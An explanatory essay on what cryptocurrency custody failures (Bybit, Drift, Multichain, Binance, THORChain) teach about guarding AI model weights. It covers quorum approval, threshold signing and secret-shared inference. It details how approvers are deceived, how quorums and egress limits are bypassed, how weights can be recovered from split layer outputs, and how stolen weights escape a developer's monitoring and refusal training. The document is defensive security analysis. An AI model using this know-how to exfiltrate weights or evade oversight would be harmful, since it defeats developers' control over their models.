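# What cryptocurrency custody failures do and do not teach about guarding AI model weights

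## Signing keys, model weights and approval by quorum

Cryptocurrency custodians hold digital money by guarding signing keys, the short secret numbers that authorise transfers. They usually require a quorum, a minimum number of people or machines who must approve a transfer before it goes ahead. Artificial intelligence companies guard model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A trained model consists largely of its weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run it. Since 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and an industry body whose members include several large developers have endorsed approval rules similar to those custodians use.

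Custodians have years of public experience with quorum approval rules, including very large thefts that succeeded despite them. Weight security has hardly any public record, so custody is an obvious place to look for lessons. But a signing key and a file of weights are different kinds of thing, and a lesson about one may not hold for the other.

### What a signing key does

A blockchain is a ledger that many independent computers keep in sync. An ordinary account on it corresponds to a private number, called the signing key, and a public number calculated from it. Nobody knows how to work out the private number from the public one in a practical amount of time. On Bitcoin and Ethereum, the two largest networks, the signing key is 256 bits (32 bytes) long and fits on a single line of text.

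To move funds, the owner writes a message ("send five coins from this account to that one") and combines it with the private signing key to produce a signature. Any computer can then use the public number to check that the signer held that key and that nobody has altered the message since. A well-made signature reveals nothing useful about the key, so an owner can sign thousands of times while the key stays on one device.

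The computers on the network check only that the signature is valid and that the account holds the money before they enter the transfer in the ledger. The transfer goes through whether the owner signed, a thief signed with a stolen copy of the key, or the owner signed after a fraudster misled them about the contents of the message.

### What a thief can do with weights

A large language model is a long, fixed series of arithmetic operations. The software breaks a user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns them into numbers and multiplies those numbers by the weights, layer after layer, to compute a score for every possible next token. It then picks one and repeats the process. Without the weights, these operations produce gibberish.

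The most detailed public study of how to protect weights comes from RAND (2024), a US research organisation that interviewed some thirty experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. It concentrated on frontier models, meaning models at or near the most capable level of their time, whose weights take up terabytes of storage. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief pays none of that, but needs computing power to run the model and its architecture, the plan of layers into which the weights fit. RAND estimated the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The thief would first have to assemble enough processors to hold the whole model, but a well-funded group could probably rent them. RAND considered the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights,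 because it is small and many engineers have to know it, and thought that a thief might work it out from the weights anyway.

Possession of the weights matters because a developer normally controls use of its model by filtering requests, watching for abuse and closing accounts. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) warns that a thief could run the model on outside machines, beyond the company's monitoring and safeguards. Anthropic's policy also treats it as likely that anyone free to train the model further could easily remove its trained refusals. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide for organisations that deploy AI, lists degraded performance and targeted attacks among the possible results of stolen or altered weights, so protecting the weights means controlling who can change the file as well as who can copy it.

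All this applies only to weights that a developer intends to keep private. RAND pointed out that securing particular copies of a model's weights has no value once the developer has published them.

### Two out of three

In a t-of-n quorum, any t of the n parties can approve an action. Suppose a company that holds cryptocurrency requires any two of its operations desk, compliance officer and treasurer to approve each transfer. This 2-of-3 quorum survives one theft, because a thief who takes over the treasurer's approval still needs another. It also survives one loss, because the other two can still approve transfers if the treasurer's device is lost. In general, a t-of-n quorum tolerates t − 1 thefts and n − t losses. Requiring all three approvals would make theft harder, but a single lost device would then freeze the money.

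Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of taking over any one of the three approvers in a given year, and that the three chances are independent. The chance of taking over at least two is 3p² − 2p³ with p = 0.05, or only about 0.7 per cent. That result is low mainly because the chances are assumed to be independent. If there is also a 2 per cent chance of an event that compromises all three together, such as a fault in software they all use, the total rises to about 2.7 per cent, mostly because of the shared event.

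Custodians implement a quorum in three ways, which differ in what each party holds and in what happens when a key is used.

In a multisignature wallet, or multisig, the three officers have separate keys and there is no common secret. On Ethereum, such a wallet is a small program stored on the blockchain. It lists three public numbers, one for each key, and releases funds only when it receives valid signatures matching two of them. Anyone can inspect this rule and see afterwards which two officers signed. A thief needs two keys, a flaw in the program, or a way to get the program replaced.

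Secret sharing starts from a single key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979, and for a 2-of-3 quorum it needs only a straight line. Let the key be the number 7. A computer picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line y = 7 + 4x. The operations desk receives the value at x = 1, which is 11; compliance receives 15, the value at x = 2; the treasurer receives 19, at x = 3. Two points fix a line, so any two officers can follow it back to x = 0, where they find the key. From 11 and 19 the slope is (19 − 11)/2 = 4, and 11 − 4 = 7. One point fixes nothing: a line through 11 at x = 1 can start from any value at all, and the operations desk's share is as consistent with a key of 3 or 12 as with 7. (Real systems do the arithmetic modulo a large prime number, which makes the secrecy exact, and use a curve of degree t − 1 where the quorum is larger than two.)

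To spend the money, two officers bring their shares of the key to one machine, which rebuilds the key and signs the transaction. While the machine holds the whole key, anyone who controls the machine can copy it and then spend the money without the officers' approval.

In threshold signing, each officer's machine holds a share of one key, but the machines never put the shares together. Instead, two machines each calculate a partial signature, and the partial signatures combine into a complete one. The machines can also create their shares jointly at the start, so that the whole key never exists anywhere. Threshold signing relies on convenient properties of the arithmetic in signature schemes. It is a form of multi-party computation (MPC), in which several parties calculate a result from secret inputs without revealing the inputs to one another. The blockchain receives what looks like an ordinary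 signature from an ordinary key, so outsiders cannot tell that two officers approved, or whether any quorum exists, and have to trust the custodian's records.

For an encrypted file of weights, the counterpart of multisig is an access system that opens the file when two of the three officers approve. Secret sharing can apply to the key-encryption key, which is used only to decrypt the key that encrypts the weights. The key-encryption key is as short and as easy to split as a signing key, and once two officers have rebuilt it, some machine can decrypt the file. The counterpart of threshold signing would be to run the model on shares of its weights, with no machine ever holding the full weights.

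### RAND's five security levels

The strength a quorum needs depends on the attacker. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) for each class. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 also meets the requirements of SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some measures RAND listed for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack everyone at once | Best-effort encryption; a log of access |
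| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights on servers only; encryption keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies, insiders | Approval by several people; interfaces that resist copying |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on output; confidential computing |
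| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

The confidential computing at SL4 relies on trusted execution environments (TEEs), areas of a processor that the hardware isolates to keep data hidden even from the machine's operator. A TEE can also supply attestation, which is signed evidence of the software it is running. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights, but RAND judged it not yet ready for production in mid-2024.

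By RAND's definitions, a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the matching attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach. Its experts largely agreed on the two lowest levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The levels are best read as informed estimates that are least certain for the most dangerous attackers.

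Approval by several people becomes a requirement at SL3, the first level that deals with insiders. At least two people have to approve any change to sensitive code, and RAND called it critical that nobody can bypass the rule, for instance through a "force submit" function or by opening the files directly. Each intentional copy of the full weights needs its own approval from several people, including a key executive such as the chief information security officer. RAND also capped how many people have access: 100 for running code under a strict limit on output, 50 for direct work with the weights on an isolated network, and 20 for making copies. Some of its experts wanted to cut the total number of people with access to the low tens, but others thought that unnecessary or unworkable.

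The strength of a two-approval rule depends on those head counts. If any two people from a pool of 20 could approve, the same 5 per cent risk per person would give an attacker a 26 per cent chance of controlling at least two of them in a year, against 0.7 per cent for two out of three. Requiring one named executive to be among the two approvers would cut the figure to about 3 per cent. When a company announces that it requires two-party approval, outsiders can therefore tell little about the rule's strength unless they know how many people can approve.

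### What developers say they do

Anthropic made the early public case for two-party control in *Frontier Model Security* (July 2023). It called the practice necessary for securing advanced AI systems and compared it to the two keys that open the most secure vaults. Nobody would have standing access to critical production systems. An employee who needed access would ask a colleague for it, give a business reason and receive it for a limited time. Anthropic wanted the rule to cover every system used in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models. It argued that even small AI companies could manage this and said it was putting the rule into practice.

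In October 2024, Anthropic gave more detail on the page where it publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), which ties its safeguards to what its models can do. It set out a non-binding plan to end persistent, high-privilege access to weights through multi-party authorisation and compulsory review of production code. By May 2025 it described the control as working. An employee who needs access to weights authenticates with a physical security key, gives a justification and gets authorisation from a second person at the time of the request, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic presented two-party authorisation as ordinary good practice borrowed from other security-conscious organisations. It considered its egress limit more distinctive, a cap on how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights, which is meant to hinder unauthorised copying.

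As Anthropic describes it, an access system enforces this quorum, and the company does not mention splitting keys among the approvers. Of the three custody forms, it most resembles multisig, but a public network of independent computers enforces a multisig wallet's rule, while Anthropic's own software enforces this one. Anyone able to rewrite or bypass that software would not need either employee's approval. Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its unfinished work.

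Two-party control is part of Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, whose security half should leave the company highly protected against most attempts to steal weights. The standard covers criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary employees. It excludes states that single Anthropic out and "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access to them. That definition includes everyone entitled to use the two-party procedure. The control still constrains these people, because each has to persuade a colleague, but Anthropic does not claim under ASL-3 to be highly protected against them. RAND's SL3, by contrast, aims to stop insiders in general. According to Anthropic's list of changes, the only insiders excluded before a May 2025 revision were "highly sophisticated state-compromised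 insiders."

A quorum at the developer does not protect copies of the weights on a partner's servers, so those copies need their own rules. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have equivalent controls, including code review by several people and approval of access for model deployments.

The company's newest statement is the Frontier Safety Roadmap of Anthropic (2026), with goals as of 19 October 2026. Anthropic aims to broadly harden its internal systems against attempts to compromise weights and training by July 2027. It reports that it has built prototype environments to measure how much isolated networks would reduce productivity, and it plans to run some inference (using a trained model to produce output) in isolated environments soon. In May it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. Anthropic says it will keep its ASL-3 protections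 at least as rigorous as they are now. These presumably include two-party control, although the public version of the roadmap, from which the company has removed some details, does not mention it by name. Anthropic's current scaling policy describes roadmap goals as public goals against which the company will grade itself and "not hard commitments".

The clearest text for the wider industry is the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices. The Forum, founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, based the brief on its members' published material and talks with their security staff. The brief recommends encrypting stored weights and using quorum-based access, in which two or more privileged administrators must cooperate on security-critical tasks. It describes these as starting points that may not suit every firm, and does not report which members apply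 a quorum to weights or how many approvers they require.

### When a custody lesson carries over

Both industries ask two or more people to agree before something valuable moves. Any lesson for guarding weights depends on why particular thefts of cryptocurrency succeeded. Without looking at that, one can't conclude that quorums will fail to protect weights because they failed to protect cryptocurrency, or that the two are too different for custody to teach anything.

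A custody failure is relevant to guarding model weights if the mechanism that caused it also exists where developers keep the weights. When thieves robbed the exchange Bybit in 2025, the people who approved the transfer were looking at screens that misdescribed it. The same mechanism exists at an AI developer if the employees who approve access rely on a description of the request that an attacker could falsify and have no independent way to check it. A theft that exploits a flaw in how a wallet generates signatures, so that they gradually reveal the key, could not happen to a weights file, because a weights file isn't used to sign anything. The lesson would still apply to any part of the developer's system in which approvers sign their approvals by the same flawed method.

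Four claimed differences between the two settings decide how often the mechanism will be present:

- Use: a signing key can do its work while it stays in pieces, whereas weights usually have to be whole to run.
- Noticing: a theft of cryptocurrency shows up on a public ledger, whereas a thief who copies weights leaves the original in place.
- Size: a signing key is 32 bytes long, whereas the weights of a frontier model fill terabytes.
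- Reversal: custodians and their allies can sometimes freeze or recover stolen funds, whereas nobody can call back a copied file.

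## What failed in the large custody thefts

Between February 2025 and October 2026, thieves took about $8 billion from the exchange Bybit, the trading service Drift and the exchange Binance. Neither the victims nor outside analysts reported a stolen signing key. In all three cases the thieves obtained valid signatures because another part of the approval process had failed.

### Bybit: three signatures on a hidden message

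Bybit kept a large reserve of ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, in a cold wallet, whose keys stay offline. The wallet was a multisig program from a supplier called Safe, and it released funds only when three officers signed. The officers used a Safe web page that prepared each transaction, displayed it and sent it to the officer's own device for signing.

*In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) traces the theft of 21 February 2025 through the altered code of Safe's web page and the public ledger. The attackers had taken over a Safe developer's computer and used it to change the page. Safe's other customers noticed nothing, because the new code acted only when it detected Bybit. When a Bybit officer approved a transfer, the code kept a copy of the real transaction, sent a different one to the signing device, and put the original back once the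 device had signed.

The substituted message used Ethereum's delegatecall command, which made the wallet run a small program the attackers had placed on the blockchain and let that program write to the wallet's own storage. The program's function was named "transfer" and the message specified a transfer of zero tokens, so the operation looked routine. The function actually overwrote the first slot of the wallet's storage, which held the address of the code that governs the wallet. From then on the wallet ran the attackers' code, and the attackers removed 401,347 ether and other tokens, worth more than $1.4 billion in total.

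The account of what the officers saw is partly a reconstruction. Rivas and colleagues conclude that the web page showed the officers the transfer they intended to make. At best, their signing devices would have shown a list of fields full of long strings that nobody can read at a glance, with a 1 instead of a 0 in the field for the type of operation. Less capable devices would have asked them to sign without seeing these details. Even an officer who noticed the 1 might have approved the transaction, since Bybit had made a legitimate one with the same command on 14 January.

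The wallet's program correctly confirmed that three genuine signatures matched the message it received. The failure was that the officers did not know what they were signing. Requiring more officers would have helped little as long as they all relied on the same page, which was a shared weakness like the common software fault in the earlier example of three approvers.

Rivas and colleagues also fault the wallet's design. It could run any outside program, although Bybit mostly needed plain transfers. If the wallet had been restricted to transfers, the attackers might still have diverted that day's payment, but they could not have replaced the rules for everything else in the wallet. The wallet also accepted the three signatures no matter who submitted them. The attackers submitted the final transaction themselves, and no separate service checked it against a written policy first.

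### Drift: approvals that never lapsed

Drift offers lending and trading on Solana, another blockchain. Any two members of its five-person Security Council could use Drift's administrative powers, such as accepting new kinds of collateral and setting withdrawal limits. *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), by the security firm BlockSec, reconstructs the theft of 1 April 2026 from the ledger and Drift's first timeline. BlockSec published it two days after the theft, before Drift had released a full account.

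A signed Solana transaction normally contains a recent reference to the ledger and expires within minutes if nobody submits it. A durable nonce is a stored number that can replace this reference and keep the signature valid until someone changes the number. This helps people who sign on offline machines, but the attacker used it to collect approvals and save them for later.

On 23 March four durable-nonce accounts appeared on the ledger, two linked to council members and two to the attacker. By then at least two members had signed something they did not understand. BlockSec attributes this to phishing or misleading requests but does not determine which. On 27 March Drift replaced a council member, which voided the signatures the attacker had collected. By 30 March the attacker had two valid approvals again.

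On 1 April, about a minute after Drift made a legitimate test withdrawal, the attacker submitted two saved transactions within seconds of each other. The first created and approved a proposal to hand over the administrator's role, and the second added the other approval and executed the proposal. Drift's council had a timelock of zero, so nobody had time to object between approval and execution.

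Expiry dates on approvals can make a quorum much harder to defeat. Suppose, for illustration, that a quorum is two of five members, and that each member has a 1 per cent chance on any day of approving something harmful by mistake, independently of the others. If approvals lapse after a day, an attacker needs two members to make the mistake on the same day, and the chance of this happening within a month is about 3 per cent. If approvals last indefinitely, the mistakes can fall on different days, and the chance rises to about 39 per cent.

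The attacker still had to use the administrator's role to take assets. Over the previous weeks they had issued 750 million units of a worthless token and traded it with themselves to give it a price near $1. As administrator, they made Drift accept the token as collateral, switched Drift to a price source they controlled, and relaxed the withdrawal limits. Then they borrowed real assets against the token. In about 12 minutes, 31 withdrawals removed $285.3 million.

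According to BlockSec, nobody stole the signers' keys, and the network applied the two-of-five rule exactly as Drift had set it. As at Bybit, the signers did not understand what they were approving. The measures that might have contained the mistake also failed, including the withdrawal limits, which anyone with the administrator's role could lift. Two approvals were enough to obtain that role. An AI developer's egress limit would have the same weakness if the people who approve access to weights could also raise the limit.

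### Multichain: many shares under one account

Multichain, a service for moving tokens between blockchains, protected its funds with MPC, and several operators maintained the servers that held the key shares. Whether different people really controlled the shares became clear only after Chinese police detained the chief executive, known as Zhaojun, in May 2023.

In a statement on Binance's website, Multichain's team said that it then contacted the operators and learned that their access keys to the servers had stopped working. The team said all the servers ran under Zhaojun's personal cloud account, which nobody else on the team could log in to. The Block's *Multichain ceases operations as CEO's sister is detained in China* reports that the police took his computers, phones, hardware wallets and mnemonic phrases, which are lists of words that can be used to rebuild a key.

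If the team is right, one person controlled the shares in practice, but the team is an interested party and made this claim when Zhaojun could not reply. Whoever controls a cloud account can usually copy the disks of its servers or give themselves a new login, however many operators the company has appointed. A thief therefore needs only that one account to defeat the quorum, and losing access to it stops the signing. Multichain lost access in this way after the arrest, when the people who normally signed could no longer do so.

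Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Multichain finally confirms their CEO was arrested in China* reports the team's account that an unknown party moved $130 million on 6 and 7 July. In that account, Zhaojun's sister, who had given the team access to his home computer, then moved about $107 million into her own wallets on 9 and 10 July to keep it safe. Police arrested her on 13 July, according to the team. Blockworks' *Multichain*, by contrast, reports that the team held Zhaojun and his sister responsible for the withdrawals of over $130 million.

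None of these accounts describes a flaw in the MPC mathematics. The cryptography probably held, but this is not proven because it is disputed who was behind the first transfer. The safeguard that failed was the independence of the key-share holders. A quorum's strength depends on how many people an attacker has to defeat separately, and counting shares or servers does not give that number.

### Binance: a signing system that obeyed the thief

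The largest theft involved no deceived officers, according to the first accounts. On 29 October 2026 attackers took roughly $6.3 billion from Binance's hot wallets, which stay online so that customers can withdraw money. They took most of it in about 20 minutes. Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack* describes a signing system that checks every withdrawal request against the exchange's policies and then signs it with the wallet's key.

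TRM Labs, a firm that traces stolen cryptocurrency, concluded that this system had itself signed for the attackers, because wallets on many blockchains, with different types of key and signing methods, all produced valid signatures within about half an hour. The theft of many unlike keys at once could also explain this, but control of the one system that uses them all is a simpler explanation. Binance said it had found "no evidence of any wallet private key leak", according to Live Trading News' *Binance*, an article that also promotes a commercial signing product.

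Binance first said that the attackers had used an engineer's possibly compromised laptop to reach an internal service and submit withdrawals. A day later it described further points of entry and said that the attackers had used more than one engineer's permissions. These statements date from the first days of the investigation. If they and TRM's reading are correct, the keys stayed secret and the check on each request before signing failed. The attackers had tested their code on two wallets beforehand and rehearsed on a third about four hours before the theft.

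### THORChain and flaws in threshold-signing software

THORChain lost about $10.7 million in May 2026 because of flaws in the threshold-signing software. The loss was under 1 per cent of Bybit's, but it is a confirmed case of the cryptographic safeguard itself failing.

THORChain is a network for swapping coins between blockchains. Groups of independent operators hold shares of the keys to its five vaults and sign with a threshold method called GG20. Anyone who puts down a large enough deposit can become an operator. According to THORChain's first report, the presumed attacker joined on 13 May, two days before the theft.

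In GG20, the operators' machines calculate with one another's secret numbers while those numbers stay encrypted. For this, each machine publishes a very large number that should be the product of two large primes. The attacker published one built from many smaller primes. When another machine calculated with it, the result could reveal the remainder when that machine's secret share is divided by one of those primes. An attacker who collects enough of these remainders can work out the share. For example, if a secret is below 1,001 and leaves remainders of 2, 4 and 7 when divided by 7, 11 and 13, it must be 345. Real shares are far larger and need more remainders.

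Researchers had published this weakness in 2023. THORChain's second report says the weakness alone gave an attacker about a 1 in 131,000 chance of learning anything in each signing session, so a theft would have taken millions of attempts. At the attacker's eventual pace, one million attempts would have taken nearly eight years. But the software had two other flaws. It checked two halves of a proof separately without tying them together, and it hid a sensitive value behind a random number drawn from too small a range. Together, the three flaws made the leak certain.

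The attacker deliberately made THORChain's signing fail 864 times in two and a half days. The network treated the failures as ordinary faults and charged small penalties. Once the key fragments from these failures added up to the whole key, the attacker signed alone and emptied one vault. THORChain's software refuses to sign a transaction that would leave a vault short, but the attack "went around the layer it monitors" (Rekt, *THORChain*), because the attacker no longer needed the other operators to sign.

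THORChain calls the combination a previously unknown attack, which may well be true. But the software's original maintainers had already fixed all three flaws, two in August 2023 and the third in 2024, and THORChain was running an older copy. Its team had reviewed the flaws one at a time, judged each harmless, and concentrated on moving to a different signing method. zkSecurity's *Announcing mpcsec.org* also identifies a flawed implementation of GG20 as the cause, and notes that much can go wrong when implementing a scheme that is sound in theory.

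Researchers have found other flaws of this kind without reporting any theft. Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024) disclosed one that affected several implementations, including some based on GG20. The flaw let a single dishonest participant secretly raise the number of shares needed to rebuild the key. When the participants in a 2-of-3 quorum create a key jointly, each contributes a straight line like the one in the earlier example, and the final shares lie on the sum of all the lines. If one participant contributes a curve, the sum is also a curve, and two shares are no longer enough to determine it. The likely harm is that money is frozen rather than stolen, since signatures made by the expected number of participants could be invalid.

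### Totals for 2025 and 2026

Different firms' totals for cryptocurrency theft differ by hundreds of millions of dollars. Frances's *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (2026) compares figures from the data site DefiLlama and the security firm CertiK. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) covers the first half of each year. Coin Insider's *PeckShield Reports $268.8M in November Crypto Hack Losses* gives figures from PeckShield, another security firm, for October and November 2026.

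| Who counts | 2025 | 2026 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DefiLlama | $2.72bn | $8.74bn to 31 October | Amounts stolen, before any recovery |
| CertiK | $3.35bn | $9.2bn to 31 October | Amounts stolen; a separate figure deducts money frozen or returned |
| TRM Labs | $2.3bn, January to June | $972m, January to June | Hacks and exploits, without scams or phishing |
| PeckShield | | $6.48bn in October, $268.8m in November | Major incidents, including a theft from a French bank |

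Deducting the $3.03 billion that CertiK counted as frozen or returned in October 2026, mostly from Binance, reduced that month's losses to about $3.47 billion. It is also debatable which thefts belong in the count. About half of PeckShield's total for November came from the bank Crédit Mutuel Arkéa. The attackers entered through an outside supplier's platform and sent the bank's own money to other institutions, and the bank said only that they might then have converted it into cryptocurrency. CertiK's total for November was almost the same, at $268.2 million. *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026) attributes $207.6 million of this, or 77 per cent, to 11 wallet breaches.

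The Binance theft dominates DefiLlama's total for 2026. Without it, the total to the end of October is $2.38 billion, about 5 per cent less than in the same months of 2025, although incidents rose from 120 to 325.

TRM Labs attributes about 76 per cent of the money stolen in the first half of 2026 to "infrastructure and operational compromises", which are attacks on the systems, credentials and signing arrangements that control assets. These made up only about 15 per cent of incidents. Flaws in smart contracts, the programs that run on a blockchain, caused most of the 207 incidents but a small share of the losses. TRM also says that infrastructure and operational compromises consist chiefly of stolen keys and recovery phrases. That is hard to reconcile with its inclusion of Drift, which accounts for nearly two fifths of the money in the category, because BlockSec reports that Drift's signers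 kept their keys. Most of the remaining money in the category comes from the theft of about $292 million from KelpDAO in the same month as the Drift theft.

For longer periods, individual cases give a minimum for the share of losses that came from thefts through a key or an approval. Bybit alone accounts for 51 per cent of DefiLlama's total for 2025 and about 42 per cent of CertiK's. Binance and Drift together account for between 72 and 76 per cent of the two firms' totals for 2026 to the end of October. Counting other such thefts would raise these shares. But the shares depend so much on one or two events a year that they are a poor guide to a typical theft. In TRM's figures for the first half of 2026, the average theft cost $4.7 million and the median only $219,000.

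### Attacks that nobody counted

These totals count thefts but not the attacks that custody stopped, and there is no figure for how many wallets use a quorum or how much money they hold. The totals therefore can't be used to calculate how likely a quorum is to fail in a given year, or how much safer it is than a single key. Large thefts from quorum wallets are to be expected even if quorums work well, because custodians use quorums for the largest sums, which attract the most capable thieves.

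The recorded causes are selective too, because attackers look for the easiest way in. Few large losses came through broken cryptography. That record is some evidence that breaking it is hard, but does not show that custodians could safely relax that protection. Thieves who now find it easier to deceive a signer than to extract a key would change their methods if extracting the key became easier. The explanations also come largely from the victims, who have reputations to protect, and from firms that sell security services.

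The Drift theft shows how a successful defence can go uncounted. When the council changed its membership on 27 March, it cancelled approvals that the attacker had already obtained, apparently without knowing they existed. Within three days the attacker started again, and this second attempt succeeded, so analysts went back through the ledger and found the first. If the attacker had given up on 27 March, none of the theft totals would include the attack.

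## Why a signing key can be used in pieces and weights usually cannot

Threshold signing lets a custodian use a signing key that no machine ever holds whole, provided the signature method's arithmetic allows it. An AI developer, by contrast, normally decrypts the entire weight file and loads it into processors before the model can produce any text. Weights can also be used in pieces. Researchers have run language models on machines that held only random-looking pieces of the weights, but far too slowly for a chat service.

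### Signing with two pieces of a key

The signature method that splits most easily comes from the cryptographer Claus Schnorr, who published it in 1989. Bitcoin has accepted it since 2021, and Solana uses a close variant. The signer has a private key x. For each message, the signer picks a new random number k and publishes its public counterpart, calculated in the same way as the public number that belongs to the key. A scrambling function called a hash turns the message and the public numbers into a number e, which anyone can recalculate. The signer then works out

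s = k + e·x

and publishes s. The signature consists of s and the public counterpart of k.

The formula never multiplies its two secrets, k and x, together. Two parties can therefore each hold a piece of the key, with x = x₁ + x₂, and each pick a random number, with k = k₁ + k₂. One calculates s₁ = k₁ + e·x₁ and the other s₂ = k₂ + e·x₂. Their sum is (k₁ + k₂) + e·(x₁ + x₂), which equals k + e·x.

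The table uses small numbers so that this is easy to check. Its arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11, and e = 6.

| | Party A | Party B | Sum, modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece of the key | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| Random number | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Partial signature | 3 + 6×4 = 27, which leaves 5 | 5 + 6×9 = 59, which leaves 4 | 9 |

A single signer with the full key 2 and the full random number 8 would have calculated 8 + 6×2 = 20, which also leaves a remainder of 9. The two parties got the same result without either learning the full key or the full random number.

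The public numbers also combine easily. In a toy version, the public counterpart of a private number a is the remainder when 2 to the power a is divided by 23. The two key pieces have the counterparts 16 and 6. Their product, 96, leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 23, and 4 is the counterpart of the full key. The counterparts of the random numbers are 8 and 9, and their product leaves a remainder of 3. To check the signature, a verifier computes the counterpart of s = 9, which is 6, and confirms that 3 × 4⁶ also leaves a remainder of 6.

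This version needs both parties. With Shamir's method, any two of three officers can sign if each first multiplies their share by a fixed public number. In the earlier example, the operations desk held 11 and the treasurer held 19. The multipliers for that pair are 1.5 and −0.5, so the products are 16.5 and −9.5, which add up to the key, 7. Each officer can do this multiplication alone and then sign as above.

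### Protecting the random numbers

The random number k hides the key inside the signature only if it is used once. Suppose party A reuses its random number, 3, for another message, for which e is 2. The new partial signature is 3 + 2×4 = 11, which is 0 modulo 11. Anyone who has both partial signatures can subtract one from the other, which cancels the random number and leaves 5 = 4·x₁ modulo 11. The only solution is x₁ = 4, A's piece of the key. Signing software therefore has to generate a new random number every time and delete it after use, and a machine restored from a backup must not reuse old ones.

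The plain two-party version has another weakness. If B can open many signing sessions with A at once, and can see the public value derived from A's random number before choosing its own number, B can combine A's answers into a valid signature on a message A never approved. Some protocols prevent this by making each party commit to its public value, by sending a hash of it, before seeing anyone else's. FROST, a widely used threshold version of Schnorr's method, has each signer prepare two random numbers and mix them using a factor that depends on the message and everyone's public values, so answers from one session can't be used in another.

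Custodians can also replace the pieces without changing the key. IPTF, which publishes design patterns for institutions on Ethereum's website, includes regular replacement in its pattern for MPC custody. In the toy example, A adds 3 to its piece and B subtracts 3, so they now hold 7 and 6. These still add up to 2 modulo 11, but a thief who stole A's old 4 cannot recover the key by combining it with B's new 6.

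Other signature methods are harder to split. Ethereum's ordinary accounts and older Bitcoin accounts use ECDSA, in which the signer multiplies by the secret key and then divides by the secret k. Two parties who each hold pieces of both secrets cannot do this separately, so GG20, the method THORChain used, needs the encrypted calculations that the thief exploited.

Custodians may also find it harder to sign with split keys in the future. A large enough quantum computer would break both ECDSA and Schnorr-type signatures, and IPTF rates that exposure as high for threshold custody. One standard family of replacements creates signatures by repeatedly hashing secret values. Hash functions lack the simple arithmetic structure that would let parties divide the computation, so these signatures are hard to produce efficiently from pieces of a key.

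### One layer splits, but its results give it away

A layer of a language model multiplies the list of numbers representing a token by a grid of weights, W. With a tiny grid whose rows are (2, 1) and (0, 3), an input of (1, 2) gives an output of (2×1 + 1×2, 0×1 + 3×2), or (4, 6).

The grid splits in the same way as the key. Party A holds a random grid W₁ with rows (5, −2) and (4, 1). Party B holds W₂ = W − W₁, with rows (−3, 3) and (−4, 2). From the same input, A gets (1, 6) and B gets (3, 0), which add up to (4, 6). In symbols, Wx = W₁x + W₂x.

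Large models already run on many processors, each with some of the weights. This divides the work but is not secret sharing, because each processor holds its part in readable form. A thief who gets into one processor has a usable part of the model, whereas A's random grid on its own contains no information about W.

If A and B add their outputs openly, as they did with partial signatures, both can work out all the weights from two inputs. They see that (1, 2) gives (4, 6). If (1, 0) then gives (2, 0), the first column of W must be (2, 0). Subtracting the second result from the first shows that (0, 2) gives (2, 6), so the second column is (1, 3).

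In general, if a layer takes n numbers, n sufficiently different inputs and their outputs are enough to solve for its weights. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, passes 4,096 numbers per token from one layer to the next. In principle, a text of 4,096 tokens, or about 3,000 words, would be enough to solve for the first grid of weights that multiplies them, up to rounding errors. Signatures don't reveal the key this way because each one uses a new k, which adds an unknown to every new equation. A layer uses the same W every time, with nothing to mask it.

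Some faster schemes reveal the values between layers but shuffle their order first. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) describes an attack that works out how the shuffled values line up and then solves for the weights. On small models, the recovered weights differed from the real ones by 0.0001 to 0.01 on the measure used. Recovery gets less accurate as models grow, so the attack has not yet been shown to threaten very large models. But it shows that a scheme has to hide the intermediate values properly, as well as the weights.

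### Multiplying two hidden numbers

If the intermediate values are hidden too, the input to a layer is also in pieces. A holds W₁ and a piece a of the input, B holds W₂ and the other piece b, and they want

(W₁ + W₂)(a + b) = W₁a + W₁b + W₂a + W₂b.

A can compute W₁a alone, and B can compute W₂b. The other two terms, W₁b and W₂a, each combine a secret of A's with a secret of B's, so A and B have to exchange information without revealing those secrets.

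A standard solution, which Donald Beaver published in 1991, uses random numbers prepared in advance. Say the hidden numbers are 6 and 7. A holds 2 and 10 as its pieces, and B holds 4 and −3. Before the calculation, a dealer picks the random numbers 5 and 3, multiplies them to get 15, and splits all three. A receives 1, 2 and 8, and B receives 4, 1 and 7. The parties then jointly reveal 6 − 5 = 1 and 7 − 3 = 4. These differences reveal nothing about 6 and 7, because the parties do not know the dealer's 5 and 3. (Real systems work modulo a large number, which makes this exact.)

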